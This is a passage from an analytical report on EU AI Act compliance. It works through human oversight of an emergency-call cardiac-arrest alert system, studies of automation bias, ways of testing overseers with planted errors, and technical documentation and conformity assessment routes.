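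The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, reached full draft stage in November 2025. That draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends an earlier specification, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The scope of the previous draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2024), covers the whole life of a system, whereas Article 14 concerns the period of use. The wider scope is helpful because developers settle much of what an overseer can see and do long before release. But the document is guidance, and following it gives no presumption of conformity.

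### A time budget for one alert

The emergency-call system produces 5,760 alerts a year, about 16 a day, and 69% of them are false. A true alert is useful only if the dispatcher has enough seconds to act on it.

Suppose the emergency service wants dispatchers to begin instructions for chest compressions within 150 seconds of answering. In the Copenhagen trial, alerts came on average about 84 seconds into the call. That would leave 66 seconds. All the other times here are assumptions, which a provider would have to replace with measurements from a real control room:

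| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 5 |
| Let the caller finish and change the subject | 10 |
| Ask whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, and understand the answer | 25 |
| Decide, and send an ambulance at high priority | 10 |
| **Total** | **50** |

The dispatcher has 16 seconds to spare, but only for an alert that arrives at the average time. An alert that arrives more than 100 seconds into the call leaves the dispatcher too little time to meet the limit. If a quarter of the true alerts came later than that, the dispatcher would start the instructions too late in up to 450 cases a year, however well trained and attentive they are. The provider should therefore base the time budget on late alerts instead of the average one.

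It could also make the system alert sooner, but with more mistakes. A better screen might save a few seconds without adding mistakes, for example by showing the alert next to the field in which the dispatcher is typing. "Possible cardiac arrest: check breathing" is better wording than "Cardiac arrest detected" because it gives the dispatcher a next step and reflects the uncertainty of an alert that is correct 31% of the time.

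Alert-triggered intervention fits this system best. Each false alert takes the dispatcher about 40 seconds, so the 3,960 false alerts a year take 44 hours in total. If calls last three minutes on average, having a second person listen to every call would take 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time jobs. Retrospective review is worth adding because it can find the 200 missed arrests, but it can only help later patients. During the call, those 200 patients still depend on the dispatcher listening as carefully as before.

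The check can also lead dispatchers to miss real arrests. If they wrongly dismiss 10% of the true alerts after asking their questions, they act on 1,620 arrests instead of 1,800. That is 81% of all arrests, below the provider's 85% minimum. The provider set this minimum for the software alone, but the patient's chances depend on the software and the dispatcher together.

### Several alerts at once

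Suppose the service sends every alert to one senior reviewer to make decisions more consistent. The reviewer decides within 50 seconds, but each alert takes two minutes, including the notes. Alerts arrive every 91 minutes on average, but if they arrive at random, about 2% of them, or roughly 125 a year, will come while the reviewer is busy. About 40 of these will concern real arrests.

The delays are long compared with the 66 seconds available. If three alerts arrive together, the reviewer starts on one immediately, another after two minutes and the last after four. The first decision comes in time, but the other two reviews start too late. Alerts also cluster more than they would by chance, because several people may phone about the same collapse and a heatwave can cause many cardiac arrests in one afternoon.

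The draft standard has a heading for "overload and conflict", and a provider needs to plan for both. For overload, the service could require the dispatcher to treat an alert as true if the reviewer hasn't responded within 15 seconds. For the 125 alerts that arrive while the reviewer is busy, this rule would send about 86 ambulances unnecessarily each year, which is probably acceptable because it avoids leaving 40 patients in a queue. For conflict, someone has to decide in advance whose judgment prevails if the dispatcher hears normal breathing but the reviewer believes the alert.

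Letting each dispatcher judge the alert on their own call would be simpler. Alerts wouldn't queue for a reviewer, because each dispatcher has only one caller. But three dispatchers may still confirm three cardiac arrests when only one ambulance is free. The system's scores are a poor way to choose between them, because a higher score means that an arrest is more likely, not that the patient is easier to reach or save.

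### How oversight fails in practice

Even when overseers have enough time, oversight can fail because of how their organisation treats them. The EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier research: overseers need a means of intervening, relevant information, the freedom to use their own judgement, and intentions that fit the role. Its paper also states that the organisation must provide time and training. The paper is more sceptical than the Spanish guide, and gives cases in which a person was formally in charge but could do little.

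Automatic software on the Boeing 737 MAX sometimes pushed the plane's nose down unexpectedly, and two planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS attributes the pilots' difficulty in overriding the software partly to limited transparency and inadequate training. A dispatcher faces a much milder version of the same lack of information when the screen shows an alert but not whether the sound was good enough to analyse.

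Content moderators for social media companies often have only seconds to judge each item that an automated system has flagged. A better explanation of the flag would be of little use if they had no time to read it.

People can lack competence in the rare moments when they need it most. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disengaged after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had too little training in flying manually in such conditions, failed to recover from a stall. All 228 people on board died. Dispatchers who have worked with alerts for years may similarly get worse at recognising a cardiac arrest without them. A service can reduce this risk by having dispatchers practise without the system, which also prepares them for outages.

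Between 2014 and 2019, the Polish employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A check of the software alone would have missed these problems because it did include an override function.

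Poor incentives were the main problem in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. Employees were responsible for reviewing the debt notices and had the power to stop wrong ones, but many processed them without a proper review because performance targets rewarded volume.

If an emergency service investigates every dispatcher who dismisses a true alert but nobody who follows a false one, it unintentionally encourages dispatchers to protect themselves by sending an ambulance every time. That would mean 3,960 unnecessary trips a year. The EDPS warns against making overseers scapegoats for faults in the system around them, and in this case doing so would also make their decisions worse.

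The provider can't control how a service treats its staff, and an assessor who examines the system before release can't see it. But the provider can put minimum conditions in the instructions for use, such as a rule that dispatchers may dismiss an alert without permission. The service must follow those instructions, and an authority can later check whether it did.

### When the system is faster than a person

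Some systems act too quickly for a person to intervene. In the Tempe crash, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, which would have been too late even for an operator who was watching the road. The draft standard has a heading for the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", which is evidently meant to cover such cases.

The insulin pump example in AESIA's guide shows the difficulty. In it, a doctor validates or adjusts each dose the system proposes. This can work for a few doses a day, but pumps that adjust insulin automatically may do so every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A doctor with 100 such patients would have to approve 28,800 adjustments a day, or one every three seconds around the clock.

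People can still set limits in advance. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* discusses Recital 73 of the Act, which refers to built-in constraints that the system can't override. The doctor could set a maximum dose per hour, and the pump could stop delivering insulin and sound an alarm when the patient's blood sugar falls too low. A system that disconnects parts of an electricity network within a fraction of a second could have a list of hospitals it may never cut off and a maximum number of households it may disconnect without an engineer's approval.

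These limits let people make a decision in advance that they wouldn't have time to make while the system is running. They don't help with unforeseen dangers, and a dose below the maximum can still be wrong. Reviewing the system's actions afterwards helps to correct the limits, but it can't undo a death. If the remaining harm is severe and irreversible, and nobody could intervene in time, the provider has to make the system itself safe enough. AESIA also wants every system to have a way to deactivate it immediately and a plan for continuing the work. For an insulin pump, the plan matters as much as being able to switch the pump off, because a patient who gets no insulin is also in danger.

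### Why a general standard can't set the numbers

A teacher checking an automatically scored exam may have a week, while the dispatcher has about a minute. According to BSI, the British standards body, prEN 18229-3 isn't limited to one sector, so it has to cover both. A maximum reaction time of one minute would be pointless for exams and far too long for a surgical robot.

Staffing depends even more on local conditions. A service with 20,000 calls a year would get 576 alerts instead of 5,760. If the larger service chose the lower alert threshold that catches 95% of arrests, the same dispatchers would have 11,800 alerts to check, about twice as many. Neither AESIA nor the EDPS gives a figure for reaction times or staff numbers, and the EDPS rejects a single model for every context.

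The standard could still require the provider to write down the calculation, including how long a person has before the harm occurs, how long each step takes and how late an alert can arrive. The provider would also state the maximum number of alerts per overseer for which its claims hold, and what happens above that number. An assessor could then time a few dispatchers to check whether the provider's 50 seconds are realistic.

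A standard that covered only emergency dispatch could also set the 150 seconds, because a patient whose heart has stopped has about equally little time in any city. It couldn't set the number of dispatchers, which depends on how many people in each city call at night.

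## Testing whether human oversight works

Dispatchers with a clear screen, enough time and full authority to reject an alert may still follow false alerts or dismiss true ones. The provider of the emergency-call system relied on their judgement when it assessed the remaining risk, so an assessor needs evidence that dispatchers catch the system's mistakes in practice.

### A checklist or an experiment

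Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to test human oversight. An assessor can work through a checklist based on Article 14, asking, for example, whether overseers have had training, whether they know about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can have overseers work with the system for a set time and count how many wrong outputs they catch.

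A checklist takes little effort and quickly exposes gross failures, such as a system that nobody can switch off. But it only covers the conditions for good oversight and does not measure how well oversight works. Someone can also always add another item, such as the longest time an overseer may work without a break. An experiment does measure how well oversight works, but it requires people who know how to run one, and findings from one control room may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often the provider would have to repeat the experiment, since a software update or a change of staff could alter the result.

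The effort varies a great deal between types of experiment. For the emergency-call system it might look like this:

| Method | Effort | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | An afternoon | Training, instructions and controls exist |
| Planted errors in 120 simulated calls | About 6 hours of calls, plus scripts, actors and analysis | How often dispatchers catch errors in a test |
| Randomised trial on live calls | 16 months in Copenhagen | Whether dispatchers recognise more arrests when they see alerts |

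Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. It would be better to require an experiment when the provider relies on overseers to prevent serious harm, as it does here.

### Why a single decision can't prove automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The requirement is hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind.

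Suppose the system alerts a dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest, the caller can't tell whether the patient is breathing, and the dispatcher sends an ambulance. The patient had only fainted. The dispatcher may have trusted the machine too much, or may have made a sensible choice, since about 3 in 10 alerts are true and a missed cardiac arrest is usually fatal. Only a pattern over many decisions could distinguish the two explanations.

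Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much for a legal case, and they consider expert testimony more practical. A psychologist could review what the overseers had learned about the system and check the times in the log. If dispatchers regularly sent an ambulance two seconds after an alert, without asking the caller anything, the expert would have good reason to suspect automation bias.

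Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so someone has to check whether a warning in the instructions worked. On their reading, a provider has not done its duty just by including the warning. They also propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. This would keep a standard from going out of date, though assessors would still have to decide which studies count.

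The research should also cover algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake, in which people distrust software even when it is more accurate than they are. A warning strong enough to make dispatchers dismiss true alerts would raise their awareness of automation bias, but it would also cause deaths.

### The person, the system and the two together

To judge what oversight contributes, a provider needs three results from comparable cases: how well people do without the system, how well the system does without people, and how well they do together. If the combined result is no better than that of people alone, there is little reason to buy the system. If the combined result is worse than that of the system alone, the overseers are adding more errors than they remove.

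*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model helped doctors diagnose written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored 74% with ordinary resources and 76% when they could also use the model, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with ordinary resources. The doctors evidently ignored or misused much of the model's good advice. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled many experiments of this kind and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

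Oversight can be worthwhile even when a person and an AI system together don't outperform both the person alone and the system alone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding form in their framework is a handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails. Error detection is more demanding because people must notice wrong outputs while the system seems to be working. The most demanding form is synergy, in which people rely on the system only when they should, and the combination outperforms both.

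Article 14 aims to reduce risk and doesn't mention synergy. A provider should therefore state which function of human oversight its safety argument depends on, and test that function. For the emergency-call system, the argument depends on dispatchers detecting errors. A test in which they smoothly take over after a server failure would not be evidence that they can do so.

### Counting right and wrong reliance

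Before release, the provider has dispatchers handle 120 simulated calls, each with an alert. In 60 of them the patient is in cardiac arrest. In the other 60 the provider has planted a false alert. The results fit in a two-by-two table:

| | Dispatcher acts on the alert | Dispatcher rejects the alert |
|---|---|---|
| True alert | 54 (right to rely on the system) | 6 (wrong to reject it) |
| False alert | 15 (wrong to rely on the system) | 45 (right to reject it) |

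Dispatchers rejected 45 of the 60 false alerts, or 75% (95% confidence interval 63% to 84%). They acted on 54 of the 60 true alerts, or 90% (95% confidence interval 80% to 95%). The provider has to report both rates, because a dispatcher who rejected every alert would score 100% on the false ones.

Over a year with 3,960 false and 1,800 true alerts, dispatchers who performed like this would follow 990 false alerts and act on 1,620 true ones. Of the alerts they acted on, 62% would be true, compared with 31% of all alerts. The provider could get almost the same result by raising the alert threshold to the "high" setting it considered earlier, at which the software alone would produce 990 false alerts and 1,600 true ones. The dispatchers would catch only about 20 more arrests a year than the software would at that setting, and they would spend 40 seconds on every false alert to do so.

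A provider should always make this comparison. Dispatchers can improve on the software only by using information it doesn't have, such as the answer to a question about the patient's breathing. If they do no better than a stricter threshold, they are probably asking the wrong question or ignoring the answer.

The table also leaves out the 200 arrests a year for which no alert appears. Dispatchers who rely on the system will fail to react to these. To test for this, the provider can have dispatchers handle simulated arrests without an alert, half with the system apparently running and half with it switched off. If they recognise 80% with the system off but only 65% with it on, they have started to take the absence of an alert as a sign that there is no arrest, and the provider's estimate of the remaining risk is too low.

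### Planting errors fairly

Airports have used planted errors for years. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes software that adds realistic images of weapons or other threats to X-ray pictures at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted or missed each one. This keeps screeners attentive and measures how many threats they find.

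An emergency service can't easily copy this on live calls, because a fake alert takes time from someone who may need help. Recorded calls are safe, but the dispatcher can't ask the caller questions, such as whether the patient is breathing, so a realistic test needs actors who can answer.

The provider can also make the test too easy. If it plants false alerts on calls in which the patient is chatting in the background, every dispatcher will reject them. To prevent this, the actors should work from a random sample of the system's real false alerts. Each call must also contain enough information for a careful dispatcher to reject the alert, because otherwise following the alert isn't a mistake.

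Results can differ a lot between people. Suppose six dispatchers each handled 10 of the 60 false alerts, and one of them followed all 10. The other five then rejected 45 of 50, or 90%. The service may need to retrain that one dispatcher rather than change the screen. The usual confidence interval is too narrow because it treats the 60 decisions as independent. A test with 60 dispatchers would give a much better estimate of how another dispatcher will behave.

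A test also has to show people the AI's recommendation at the same stage as in their real work. In research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, people, even doctors, deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgement. The order depends on the job, since a teacher can mark an essay before seeing the software's score, while a dispatcher needs to see an alert about a cardiac arrest immediately.

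### What an override rate shows

Once the system is in use, the easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that overseers reject. It is not very informative by itself. If dispatchers reject 40% of the 5,760 alerts in a year, they reject 2,304. If all those rejections are correct, dispatchers act on every arrest the system detects, but they also follow 1,656 false alerts, or 42% of all false alerts. At the other extreme, they reject all 1,800 true alerts and only 504 false ones, so they act on none of the arrests the system detects.

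In general, if a share f of the alerts is false and overseers reject a smaller share r, they follow at least

(f − r) / f

of the false alerts. With f = 0.69 and r = 0.40, this gives 42%. It is a minimum, so it can expose bad oversight but never prove that oversight is good.

The same calculation applies to a case the EDPS reports, in which an audit found that Spanish police officers followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Judging their oversight from this figure requires knowing how often the system was wrong. If it was wrong in 5% of cases and the officers overrode it in exactly those cases, their oversight was perfect. If it was wrong in 20%, they followed at least three-quarters of its errors.

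For the emergency-call system, hospital records eventually supply that information. Since false alerts occur about 11 times a day, the service can soon fill in the two-by-two table with thousands of real decisions. Planted errors are still necessary before release, and afterwards for errors that occur too rarely to count.

### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg and colleagues tested dispatchers and software together on live calls, which few researchers have done. Whenever the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. The researchers then compared calls with and without the alert among the 654 in which a national register confirmed an arrest.

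Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%), compared with 304 of 336 (90.5%) for those who didn't. The difference of 2.6 percentage points could be due to chance. Both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest.

One explanation is that dispatchers didn't trust the alerts, and the researchers wished afterwards that they had provided more training. But the alerts also had little room to improve recognition. Dispatchers who couldn't see the alerts still recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the software detected, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. The software apparently detected mostly arrests that people also find easy to recognise. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised at most 9.5 percentage points more of the detected arrests, but the researchers had sized the trial to detect a difference of 10.

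The trial therefore doesn't prove that the alerts were useless. By the usual calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. In the emergency-call example, a gain of 2.6 points would mean that dispatchers recognised 47 more of the 1,800 arrests that the system detects each year. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and listened more carefully on other calls, which would hide part of the benefit.

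The trial has a bigger gap for anyone assessing oversight, because the researchers excluded false alerts from the main analysis. It therefore doesn't show whether dispatchers who saw a false alert were more likely to treat the call as a cardiac arrest than those who didn't. The researchers report that about 65% of the calls with false alerts received a full cardiac-arrest response, but this figure combines both groups.

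### Trained doctors and wrong advice

More recent trials have directly measured how often people rely on wrong AI advice by planting errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

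The doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an interval from 8 to 20. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the drop on those three was probably close to 28 points. It was presumably larger among the doctors who looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% did.

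A checklist would have missed this problem, because the doctors were trained, had the authority to ignore the advice, had other sources to check it against, and were not required to use the advice.

Better design can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 doctors and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, in which all the doctors received errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other language models rated the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. But the traffic light can also be wrong, and a green light next to bad advice might make matters worse. A provider who adds such a warning should also test oversight with errors planted in the warning itself.

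Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

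By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* concludes from a real-world trial that doctors weren't simply adopting what a chatbot wrote. Only some of the doctors had the chatbot's help, and the researchers couldn't tell from the doctors' notes who had used it. But the doctors may have ignored the chatbot, and because the trial had no planted errors, the notes don't show how they would have reacted to a bad mistake.

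### Overseers and discriminatory advice

Unlike a wrong diagnosis, discrimination often becomes visible only across many cases. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that didn't use gender or nationality, or from a "generic" one that did and favoured men and Germans.

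The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also shifted their choices against Italians.

The researchers had told the people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This warning, of the sort a provider might use to make overseers "aware", didn't prevent the discrimination.

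Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, because they often ignored the AI's advice even though following it would have earned most of them more money. When the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Even this weak influence reversed the direction of the gender bias. An assessor who saw only how often the overseers rejected the advice would have concluded that they were judging independently.

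The experiment was artificial, since participants earned a few euros by choosing people who were good at adding numbers or likely to return money. But in interviews afterwards, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should monitor the combined outcomes, because checks by individuals aren't enough.

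An earlier American experiment had a similar result. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to make pretrial decisions about defendants, with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to the summary in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make the decisions more accurate, and under some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

### Can oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

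Ben Green, one of the two researchers behind that experiment, concludes more broadly that laws requiring human oversight of government algorithms offer little protection. These laws allow a risky system on condition that a person supervises it, but people are poor supervisors. He also argues that the requirement makes the system look acceptable, so an authority can introduce software that it would otherwise have had trouble defending, and that the overseer is an obvious person to blame when something goes wrong.

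The EDPS largely accepts this argument and cites Green's 2022 paper. It wants institutions to review systems as well, for example through public evaluation and approval before anyone uses them. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of an illusion of control when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to prevent it.

One reply is that oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Walter (2023) concludes that organisations should use human overseers only in cases where they are proven to prevent harm. This position accepts Green's evidence but keeps oversight wherever it passes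 a test.

Johann Laux has proposed "institutionalised distrust", which means planning for overseers who make mistakes or have the wrong incentives. The EDPS also discusses this approach. Several people would share decisions, reviewers would rotate, and organisations would publish the results of empirical tests of their oversight. These measures would make failures easier to notice, but they depend on the organisation wanting to find them. The Joint Research Centre's interviews suggest that this can't be taken for granted.

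Human oversight is only one of the AI Act's requirements, and Article 14 is particularly concerned with the risks that remain after the others are met. Defenders of the Act can fairly cite this, but it is less convincing in practice because the provider decides how much of the remaining risk to assume the overseer will remove. Oversight has the effect Green fears if, for example, the provider assumes that dispatchers reject 95% of false alerts and nobody tests this.

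Green's criticism is therefore strongest against untested oversight. A provider that has to publish "45 of 60" can't as easily use its dispatchers as an excuse. But testing overseers doesn't show whether a system should exist at all. The EDPS, for example, would reject software that claims to recognise job applicants' emotions outright, rather than ask recruiters to correct it.

### Test conditions that a standard can't fix

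The EDPS calls for standardised ways to measure oversight. A standard could set a pass mark, such as requiring dispatchers to reject 80% of planted errors, but the same dispatchers could pass or fail depending on how the provider runs the test.

People behave differently when they know someone is testing them. A dispatcher in a simulation expects a trick and has no real patient to worry about. The dispatchers in Copenhagen took real calls, but they also knew about the trial because they had given written consent. Secret tests would avoid the problem but could destroy the staff's trust in the system and in their employer. The airport method is a reasonable compromise, because screeners know fake threats will appear but not when.

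Rare errors are harder to simulate. The doctors in the 2025 trial who received flawed advice saw errors in half of their cases, and the radiologists saw them in 30% of the cases after the first ten. Most systems that companies sell are wrong far less often, and the EDPS notes that overseers become less vigilant when obvious failures are rare. When the emergency-call system raises no alert, it has missed an arrest in about 1 call in 970. At that rate, a test with 60 missed arrests would need about 58,000 calls, or 2,900 hours of listening. Any practical test therefore has to make errors more common than they are in normal use, and will probably overstate the share that overseers catch.

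Planting errors continuously partly avoids this difficulty. If a service inserts simulated missed arrests into every dispatcher's normal week, the planted errors become part of the oversight as well as a test of it. Errors are then no longer rare in that service, and the results apply as long as the planting continues.

Fatigue is easier to include in a test, but measuring its effect takes many more alerts. Suppose dispatchers reject 75% of false alerts at the start of a shift and 60% at the end. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the provider would need about 150 planted alerts at each time, five times as many as in its whole test.

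Research can't yet fill these gaps. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of AI advice for doctors have tested it on written cases rather than during a conversation. A dispatcher with a minute to act and a frightened caller on the line may rely on a machine more or less than a doctor does with over ten minutes for each written case.

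A general standard could still require the provider to test human oversight whenever its risk assessment depends on that oversight, and to plant errors that the system has actually made. The provider would set its own acceptance criterion before the test, as it does for the software. It would then report all four numbers in the two-by-two table, how many people took part, how common the errors were, what the participants knew about the test, and when in the shift it took place. A standard only for emergency dispatch could also supply a shared set of simulated calls, so that every provider's dispatchers face the same errors.

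## Assembling the evidence and keeping it valid after release

The provider of the emergency-call system now has a risk file, test results, a description of its data, a log and a count of the false alerts its dispatchers rejected. An assessor must be able to find these documents and see which requirement each one supports. The provider must also notice when any of them is no longer accurate.

### What the technical documentation contains

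Article 11 requires the provider to write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The provider must then keep it available to authorities for ten years. Annex IV sets the minimum contents:

- a general description of the system, including its intended purpose, its versions and the instructions for use
- an account of how the provider built it, covering design choices, data, oversight measures, and dated and signed test reports
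- its capabilities and limits, with reasons for the choice of metrics
- the risk management system
- changes over the system's life, including those the provider has planned in advance
- the standards the provider followed, or the solutions it used instead
- the declaration of conformity, in which the provider takes responsibility for compliance
- the plan for monitoring the system after release

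Under the 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council, small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps" may use a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. This can reduce the writing, but a small company still needs as many recorded arrests as a large one to support a claim of 85% sensitivity. The Commission must also publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. That is only three months before the high-risk rules apply to the emergency-call system, so its provider should write the plan without waiting for the template.

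### How EN 18286 organises the work

EN 18286 sets out how a provider should run the organisation that produces this evidence. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that national bodies commented on, describes this in detail, though the published standard may differ in places. In the draft, "quality" means compliance with the law. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith notes that this surprises many people who expect it to include customer satisfaction.

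| Part of the draft | What the provider must do | Example for emergency calls |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Assign each task, and give one specific role the approval of risk controls | The head of clinical safety approves the alert threshold |
| Design control | Turn legal requirements into features that someone can test and that don't conflict | "Alert within 100 seconds" replaces "alert quickly" |
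| Testing | Write reproducible plans with numerical limits or other checkable measures | The plan names the software version, the calls and the 85% limit |
| Data | Document every step from acquisition to deletion | A record shows who labelled each call |
| Suppliers | Choose them by written criteria and keep checking their work | The provider tests each new version of the supplier's language model |
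| Corrective action | Find the cause, look for the same fault elsewhere and check that the fix worked | A fault in the sound decoder leads to a check of the provider's other products |

The provider may outsource any of this work but remains responsible for it.

A provider that follows the standard shows that somebody is in charge, that tests are planned, and that complaints reach a person who can act on them. This makes the other evidence more credible, because a company with working procedures is more likely to notice a wrong test report. But it proves almost nothing about the software, because a provider could set a minimum sensitivity of only 60%, test the system properly, pass, and file the report correctly.

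The draft's table of legal coverage lists the quality management duties in Article 17, the monitoring duty in Article 72, and the first sentence of Article 11, which requires up-to-date documentation. It lists nothing from the articles on data, logging, oversight or accuracy, and its entry on risk management counts only if the provider's risk management complies with Article 9. *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with the Act, "especially Article 17", but the table shows little coverage beyond that article.

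### Who checks the evidence

The Act has two assessment routes of its own. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs the declaration of conformity, with no outside review of the documentation required before release.

Under the other route (Annex VII), a notified body, which is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products, audits the quality management system and examines the documentation. It can also demand further tests or run its own. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate and returns for regular audits.

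| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and emergency calls | Internal control |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider's choice if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, otherwise a notified body |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product law, which then includes the AI requirements |
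| Systems that fall under both | The procedure in the product law |

The emergency-call provider can therefore assess its own system unless the software is also a medical device. In that case the provider would very probably need a notified body, because device law sets strict requirements for software that informs life-or-death decisions. The body must also have the right expertise, for which the European Parliament and Council added a list of codes in 2026. The emergency-call system would fall under at least three of them, covering medical devices, audio data and, because of the call summaries, generative AI.

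Under internal control, the provider both sets its own limits and judges its own evidence. The legislators limited outside assessment at first, partly because existing certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the risks of, for example, hiring software. That is a fair reason for a transition period, but it doesn't make a provider's own check more convincing. An emergency service can require an independent review in its contract even where the Act doesn't.

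A standard for both routes, prEN 18285, has been in preparation since October 2024. According to DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework*, it specifies procedures for providers who are preparing for or conducting an assessment.

### One claim and everything it depends on

A file of several hundred documents is hard to judge unless the provider links each requirement to a claim, and each claim to its evidence and gaps. The entry for sensitivity might look like this:

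| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Article 15: an appropriate level of accuracy |
| Claim | Version 3.2.1, at an alert threshold of 0.020, flags at least 85% of cardiac arrests in the calls it is meant for |
| Why 85% is appropriate | It equals the Copenhagen software's result and exceeds the 77.5% that dispatchers there recognised |
| Limit set before the test | Lower end of the 95% Wilson interval at 85% or more |
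| Evidence | 180 of 200 arrests flagged; interval 85.1% to 93.4% |
| Assumptions | The hospital labels are right, and no test incident appears in the training data |
| Known gaps | Only 15 arrests among second-language callers, of which the system flagged 12; a more cautious interval starts just below 85% |
| Next step | Collect 185 more second-language arrests and warn the service until then |
| Reasons to reopen the claim | A new version, a different threshold or a monitoring alarm |

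An assessor may accept the test and still reject the argument in the third row that 85% is appropriate.

The links also help when something changes. If the emergency service asks for a higher threshold, the provider can search for every claim that mentions 0.020. This will turn up the claim on sensitivity, and probably those on false alerts and dispatchers' workload. The claim about server failures can stay as it is.

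### What an assessor should ask

| Question | Sign of weak evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the tested version the one on sale? | The report gives no version number |
| When did the provider set the limit? | The limit is just below the result, and the plan has no reliable date |
| How many tests did it run? | The file contains one test, and it went well |
| Which cases did it leave out, and who decided? | "Unsuitable calls" are missing, with no count |
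| What does the evidence not cover? | The section on limitations is empty or would fit any product |
| Who could have stopped the release? | Only the sales director signed, or nobody remembers a release that failed |
| Can the provider repeat the result today? | The only record is a slide |
| What supports the claim about the system? | The provider offers its quality management certificate |

The last answer is tempting because the certificate is real and looks official.

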